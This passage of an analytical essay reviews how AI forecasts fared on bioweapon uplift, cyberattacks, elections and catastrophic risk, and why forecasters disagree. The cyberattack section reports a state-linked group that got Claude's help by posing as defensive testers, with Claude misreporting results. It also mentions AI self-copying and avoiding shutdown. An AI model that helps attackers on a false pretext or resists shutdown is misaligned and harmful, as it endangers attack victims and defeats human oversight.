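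Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one person more or less would change the comparison. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It didn't test newer models or how much AI can help people who already have training, who may be the greater worry.

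So the experts underestimated what AI could do on a test, while anyone who read the test score as a measure of danger probably overestimated AI's effect in the laboratory. A single forecast can contain both errors. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to give a novice a correct plan half the time, and a novice with a correct plan to succeed half the time, which makes the predicted success rate 25%. If AI actually gives a correct plan 90% of the time, but only 5% of novices can carry it out, the real rate is 4.5%. The prediction is then more than five times too high, even though the forecaster underestimated the AI.

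The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended in July 2026 with no known large attack of this kind. That is weak evidence against the warning, because very few people want to cause an epidemic and the companies had added safeguards by then. The trial is more direct evidence against it, since novices using mid-2025 models clearly still lacked some of the pieces.

### Cyberattacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, predicted that AI would "alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". A criminal could send one crude message to a million people or study a single victim carefully, but lacked the resources to study a million victims. AI could make it practical to tailor attacks to that many people.

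The UK AI Security Institute underestimated how fast AI's cybersecurity capabilities were growing. It first estimated that AI's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks doubled every 8 months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months. In two years, the horizon would become about 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. The newest models did better than even the faster trend predicted, but a couple of results are too few to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has made a single jump.

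Misuse followed more quickly than it had with elections. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The attackers had little trouble getting Claude's help, because they presented the work as defensive testing for a security company. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, so outsiders can't easily check the percentage.

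Two differences from the other cases probably explain this. Governments and criminals were already paying people to break into computers before AI arrived, so there was plenty of demand. An attack on software also needs no laboratory, and an AI agent finds out almost at once whether a step has worked. Progress on tests is therefore a better guide to real harm in cybersecurity than in biology. It is still imperfect, and the best-known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, had no malicious person behind it.

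### Did safety advocates cry wolf?

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

If this means that advocates repeatedly predicted a catastrophe by a date that has now passed, there is little evidence for it. The two best-known appeals of 2023, an open letter asking for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement on extinction, gave no dates for a disaster. That year the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043. Soon after Roose's remark, one advocate publicly asked for specific predictions that had failed and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of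 them sympathetic, so the lack of examples proves little. But several prominent critics who made the accusation hadn't cited any examples either.

The charge fits the election warnings better, but the best-known people who gave those warnings were not mainly people who worry about extinction. Gary Marcus, one of the most vocal in 2023, regards the *AI 2027* scenario as fiction.

Some safety groups set their thresholds for danger too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that they could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any model they couldn't prove trustworthy. GPT-3 had already reached the bottom of that range in 2020, and Meta had released a model above that minimum for anyone to download. The proposal didn't predict a disaster,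 but it makes sense only if models of that size are much more dangerous than they have turned out to be.

A more serious version of the charge is that no outcome could prove the warnings wrong, because advocates say that a system "could" cause disaster or that they "cannot rule out" that it will. They say similar things about successive generations of models, so listeners can't tell which generation to worry about. Often the same people give the warnings. Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark all helped write both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement, and Amodei later gave the warning about biology. False alarms also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists possible harms from exaggerating AI's effect on elections, including bad policy, less attention to other problems and lower trust in democracy.

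The usual defence of false alarms is that a good alarm can be wrong most of the time. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £100 million of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of damage is above 1%, so up to 99 in 100 such alarms could be false. The arithmetic is right, but the defence works only for advocates who give a probability and lower it when the harm doesn't come. OpenAI came fairly close to this standard with GPT-2, since it said what might change its plans, looked for misuse and then released the model.

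Few later warnings have included anything so specific. The advocate who asked for failed predictions did set a deadline, writing that if AI capable of taking control from humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf.

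## What explains the errors and the views that did not move

The same forecasters often made errors in both directions at once. This does not fit well with the accusation that safety advocates cry wolf, which implies a bias towards expecting too much too soon, or with the accusation that sceptics have the opposite bias.

| Forecasters | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Scores in mathematics and exams | Ability to classify altered images |
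| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Scores in mathematics and exams | Progress in climate technology |
| AI Digest survey, 2024–25 | AI companies' revenue; hacking ability | Public concern about technology |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | Benchmark scores; public concern |

Some groups erred mostly in one direction. The most famous early AI researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon, while the researchers who answered the 2022 survey expected many milestones years too late. Since both groups worked in AI, the profession has no fixed bias toward forecasting too early or too late. A useful explanation has to predict which quantities people will misjudge and in which direction.

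### Growth that compounds

One possible explanation for the errors is *exponential-growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps growing by a constant percentage. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a rapidly growing series and asked them to guess how it would continue. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

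Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and has just gone from 1 to 2. Someone who expects it to keep adding 1 every four months will predict that the next reading is 3, but it will be 4. They will predict that the quantity reaches 7 two years after it was 1, but it will reach 64. The bias should therefore make forecasts too low, and by much more over many doublings than over one.

Underestimating exponential growth partly explains the errors about AI companies' revenue, which grew much faster than the AI Digest respondents expected. But many of them were already thinking in multiples and expected revenue to double or triple. Cotra's spreadsheet also compounded its growth rates correctly, and her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress she entered. The explanation fits the mathematics scores badly, because most of the surprise came within about a year and a score capped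 at 100% can't keep doubling.

The bias can't explain overestimates, such as the 2022 forecasts for climate technology. It probably matters most for people who rely on intuition about dates many doublings away, and least for those who calculate from an explicit growth rate.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence can produce errors in either direction. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking visitors to his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, given as ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how well the best AI system would do against human entrants in a programming contest. A range of 0 to 100% was certain to contain the answer, but the ranges people gave were so narrow and varied so much that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

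This method can reveal overconfidence years before anyone knows the results. A single question wouldn't be enough, since a well-calibrated group will sometimes miss the same surprise. But Carlini found the same pattern on every question, both among people who expect AI to put everyone out of work soon and among people who think language models will never be useful.

Not every group is so overconfident. The AI Digest respondents' ranges for benchmark scores one year ahead were about the right width, though their ranges for revenue were much worse. People may judge their own uncertainty better when the period is shorter and the measure is familiar.

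Narrow ranges explain why the results shocked people so much, but not why most people erred in the same direction. If forecasters were overconfident but otherwise unbiased, their individual errors would be large but their median forecast would still be close. In 2022 the median forecasts for mathematics were far too low, so something besides overconfidence must explain the direction of the errors.

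### Disputes about the right comparison

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a new event from how often similar events happened before. The set of past cases they use is called a *reference class*, and choosing the wrong one can produce almost any error.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a long debate between forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and one compared the worried group's theories to Y2K, the fear that computers everywhere would fail at the start of 2000. The worried group reasoned from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Each side could fairly say that AI is unlike the other's examples.

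Learning more about the examples can help, though it can't show whether they are the right comparison. One worried participant lowered their estimate after looking into how often other mammal species had died out once humans appeared.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why a single probability can be misleading. Suppose you know that at least one side of the die has a star, and at most four do. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might reasonably say 4/6. The answers differ because you don't know how many stars there are, and CSET argues that this kind of ignorance contributes more to uncertainty about AI risk than randomness does. Giving both numbers would be more honest than averaging them, but a range from well under 1% to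 over 20% wouldn't help a government much.

Forecasters' choice of reference class explains their lasting disagreements better than it explains their errors, because in hindsight it is easy to find a comparison that would have given the correct answer. Meserole compared the 2024 elections with earlier ones and was nearly right, while Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on an old image classifier and was wrong.

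### Test scores and practical effects

Another explanation is that AI improves faster on benchmarks than in ordinary use. If so, people who extrapolate from benchmark scores would overestimate how useful or dangerous AI will be. The trial of novices in the laboratory fits this explanation well, since AI had matched expert virologists on a test but didn't measurably help the novices complete the core tasks. METR's trial fits too, because experienced programmers expected AI tools to save them time, but the tools slowed them down.

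Revenue is the main counterexample. The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well but underestimated how much customers would pay. Hacking is another, since attackers were using AI for real break-ins soon after its hacking scores rose. The gap between scores and effects varies by field, and seems smallest where an AI gets quick feedback on whether its work succeeded.

This explanation also accounts for some disagreement about the future. A few of the sceptics in the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised thought that even an AI that could do most mental work would leave a "long tail" of tasks for people. Some also thought an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Someone with those views could forecast every benchmark result correctly and still expect little danger this century.

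### Deference, money and respectability

If social explanations are right, people's forecasts should resemble those of the people around them. Lifland's 2024 shift towards earlier dates is a likely example, because he attributed it partly to the people he was spending time with.

Deference is reasonable for newcomers, but it can make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one person works out a 50% chance of catastrophe and nine others adopt the figure out of respect. A newcomer who hears 50% from all ten may not realise that only one of them worked it out.

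There is some direct evidence that peers influence forecasters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the most informative questions for both worried and sceptical forecasters was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks conformity probably explains less of this than it might seem, because if peers whose judgement they trust have all changed their minds by 2030, those peers have probably learned something important.

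Companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate progress, because it attracts investors. Forecasts for meat grown from animal cells were too optimistic, and some people blame companies that wanted to raise money. But the companies may have been sincere, since the people most optimistic about a technology are the most likely to work on it. This self-selection could also explain why the climate experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The heads of AI companies now expect superintelligence much sooner than most outside experts do, and nobody can yet say whether that reflects better information, self-selection or salesmanship. Safety organisations have an incentive to exaggerate risk, since their donations depend partly on people being worried.

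The wish to sound respectable should push forecasts the other way, towards ordinary-looking futures. In 2026 a former journalist recalled that he had dismissed worries about AI in 2015 partly because he disliked anything that resembled futurism. He had also assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening, and he now thinks those institutions were much worse at prediction than he had believed.

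His account is believable because it's about himself. It is much harder to show that social pressure affected someone else, as Yudkowsky has suggested about Cotra, because almost anyone can offer that explanation for a number they dislike. The direction of social pressure also varies. It made AI risk embarrassing to discuss in many newsrooms in 2015, and it may make a low estimate embarrassing in some safety organisations now.

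### Two verdicts on the forecasters

People who grade forecasters can also be biased. In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel thought that a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, and that too much deference to figures like Yudkowsky might be an important reason. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) lists six reasons for trusting Yudkowsky's estimates less.

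The clearest two are old forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, which he thought would probably lead to human extinction, by 2010 at the latest. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also included three claims that he admitted were more open to dispute:

- the forecast of a sudden takeoff that needed little computing power
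- an estimate of around 50% for AI catastrophe in the early 2010s, when he thought the arguments still had large gaps
- the use of a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave.

His last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and that he disowns on his website everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. One compared citing the forecast to digging up an old school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age devote years to the belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He also thought the forecast was strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

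Another critic argued that people with cleaner track records mostly have them because they never made big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but that this mattered little, because people should look to pioneers for ideas worth taking seriously, not exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but replied that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

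Garfinkel seems right about this. A donor could fund work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone first, that work still matters in 95% of possible futures. If the chance is 99%, it matters in only 1% of them, so the donor should value it about 1/95 as much.

Garfinkel's critics also pointed out that many researchers had since moved towards Yudkowsky's views. He replied by imagining someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would make everybody else raise their estimates, perhaps from 1% to 5%, but that wouldn't show that 50% had been a good estimate. He later accepted, however, that his essay had not properly defended its main claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky.

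In 2026, the former journalist reached almost the opposite verdict about the wider safety community. At a conference in 2015, he had been dismayed that so many people worried about AI instead of global poverty or animal welfare, and he published an article treating this as a mistake. He now thinks he was obviously wrong. He names people he met there who went on to help found Anthropic, shape the character of its model Claude, and start the safety group Redwood Research. He also cites the accurate forecasts that Cotra and Peter Wildeford made for 2025, and says he trusts the community's predictions far more than he used to.

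Some readers replied that being right about AI progress doesn't show that the community made AI safer. One thought the community might have made things worse by interesting future company founders in AI and so starting the race earlier. The journalist now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, so he is no longer a neutral observer. But he was criticising his own earlier judgement, which counts in his favour.

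Every item on both lists could be accurate. If a forecaster makes 40 predictions and gets 20 right, a critic can list six errors and an admirer six successes, but readers can't work out the overall score from either list. Garfinkel warned readers that he had deliberately chosen bad examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The selection in the 2026 essay is harder to notice. It cites conference guests whose careers went well and Cotra's third place in a survey with hundreds of respondents, where someone was bound to do well by luck. However, Cotra was already well known as a forecaster, so luck is a less likely explanation for her result than it would be for a stranger's.

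Vague wording makes both praise and criticism of past forecasts hard to test. The essay credits the community with being open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, and it is hard to imagine what would have proved that wrong. A charge of overconfidence can be just as hard to test. No event has shown that 50% was too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so the charge depends on whether the reader thinks the arguments of the time were weak.

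Hindsight can also lead people to judge the same person too harshly or too generously. Once many people accept an idea, they forget how hard it was to think of and give its inventor too little credit. But a career in AI safety also looks wiser now than it could have in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed or anyone had invented the transformer, so the journalist's doubts may have been more reasonable than he now thinks.

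Graders can avoid much of this by choosing the questions before they know the answers, as tournaments do. If it's too late for that, they can at least grade everything in a document. The blogger who went through the whole Hanson-Yudkowsky debate came closer to this than either list did, and found only a slight advantage for Hanson.

### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have moved by decades, but many people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe have hardly changed. A simple explanation would be that sceptics don't know the arguments for that risk.

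Field found some support for this in his survey of AI experts, whose answers fell into two broad groups. One group sees future AI as a tool that people can control, and tends to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees it as more like an agent, which may develop a drive to preserve itself. About 63% of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

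That doesn't show that reading the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read them. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The two groups were less opposed than their labels make them sound, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

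The Forecasting Research Institute tested the explanation more directly in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two other experts) worked for eight weeks with eleven people who were concerned about AI, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

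The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*. In this study, a crux was a question that would be settled by 2030 and whose answer would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth.

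| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
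| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, yet their views had barely moved closer. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may still explain why some AI experts aren't worried, but it can't explain these sceptics' views. However, people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and a few on each side still complained that the other had misunderstood them.

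Researchers in other fields also hold on to their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among researchers looking back on similar projects, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Both sides in the study thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work this century, which rules out the popular explanation that sceptics expect AI to remain weak. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far more capable than humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

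The definition of catastrophe made the gap between the two sides look somewhat larger. The definition required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world where AI took control and left most people alive would not count. One reader of the results agreed with the concerned group on most points but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But definitions can't be the main cause of the gap, because the two sides still put the chance that AI would kill most people at 1% and 32%.

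Timing matters more, because the two groups gave similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years, but the concerned group put most of its probability in this century. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. If the sceptics' 30% chance were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. Several sceptics thought their own low figures were still worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

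### Why new results changed so little

The participants could not find any event before 2030 that would bring them much closer together. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

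Sceptics' views did not move partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster can't think their own estimate is more than 10% likely to rise tenfold, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%.

The other reason is that both sides expected many of the same things. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI did so in 2025, so both forecasts were too late, and the experts' smaller error was only weak evidence for their view of extinction risk.

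Such evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of happening if the concerned view is right and a 50% chance if the sceptical view is right. When it happens, it multiplies the odds of the concerned view by 1.2, which raises a probability of 0.10% to 0.12%. Going from 0.10% to 20% would take about 30 independent results of the same strength. Evidence this weak would also explain why accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

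The two sides also looked to different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing an AI seek power in a harmful way. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of roughly this kind, so asking the same 22 people the same questions again would be valuable. They might still disagree, since Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that each side would interpret such an event differently. If an AI "resisted shutdown", for example, a concerned forecaster might picture a struggle with a government, while a sceptic might picture a program that met the definition only on a technicality.

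An unchanged estimate therefore proves neither a closed mind nor good judgement. Carlsmith doubled his own estimate after noticing that his beliefs were inconsistent, which required no new result. The participants in the collaboration may have had similar inconsistencies that eight weeks of looking for evidence would not reveal.
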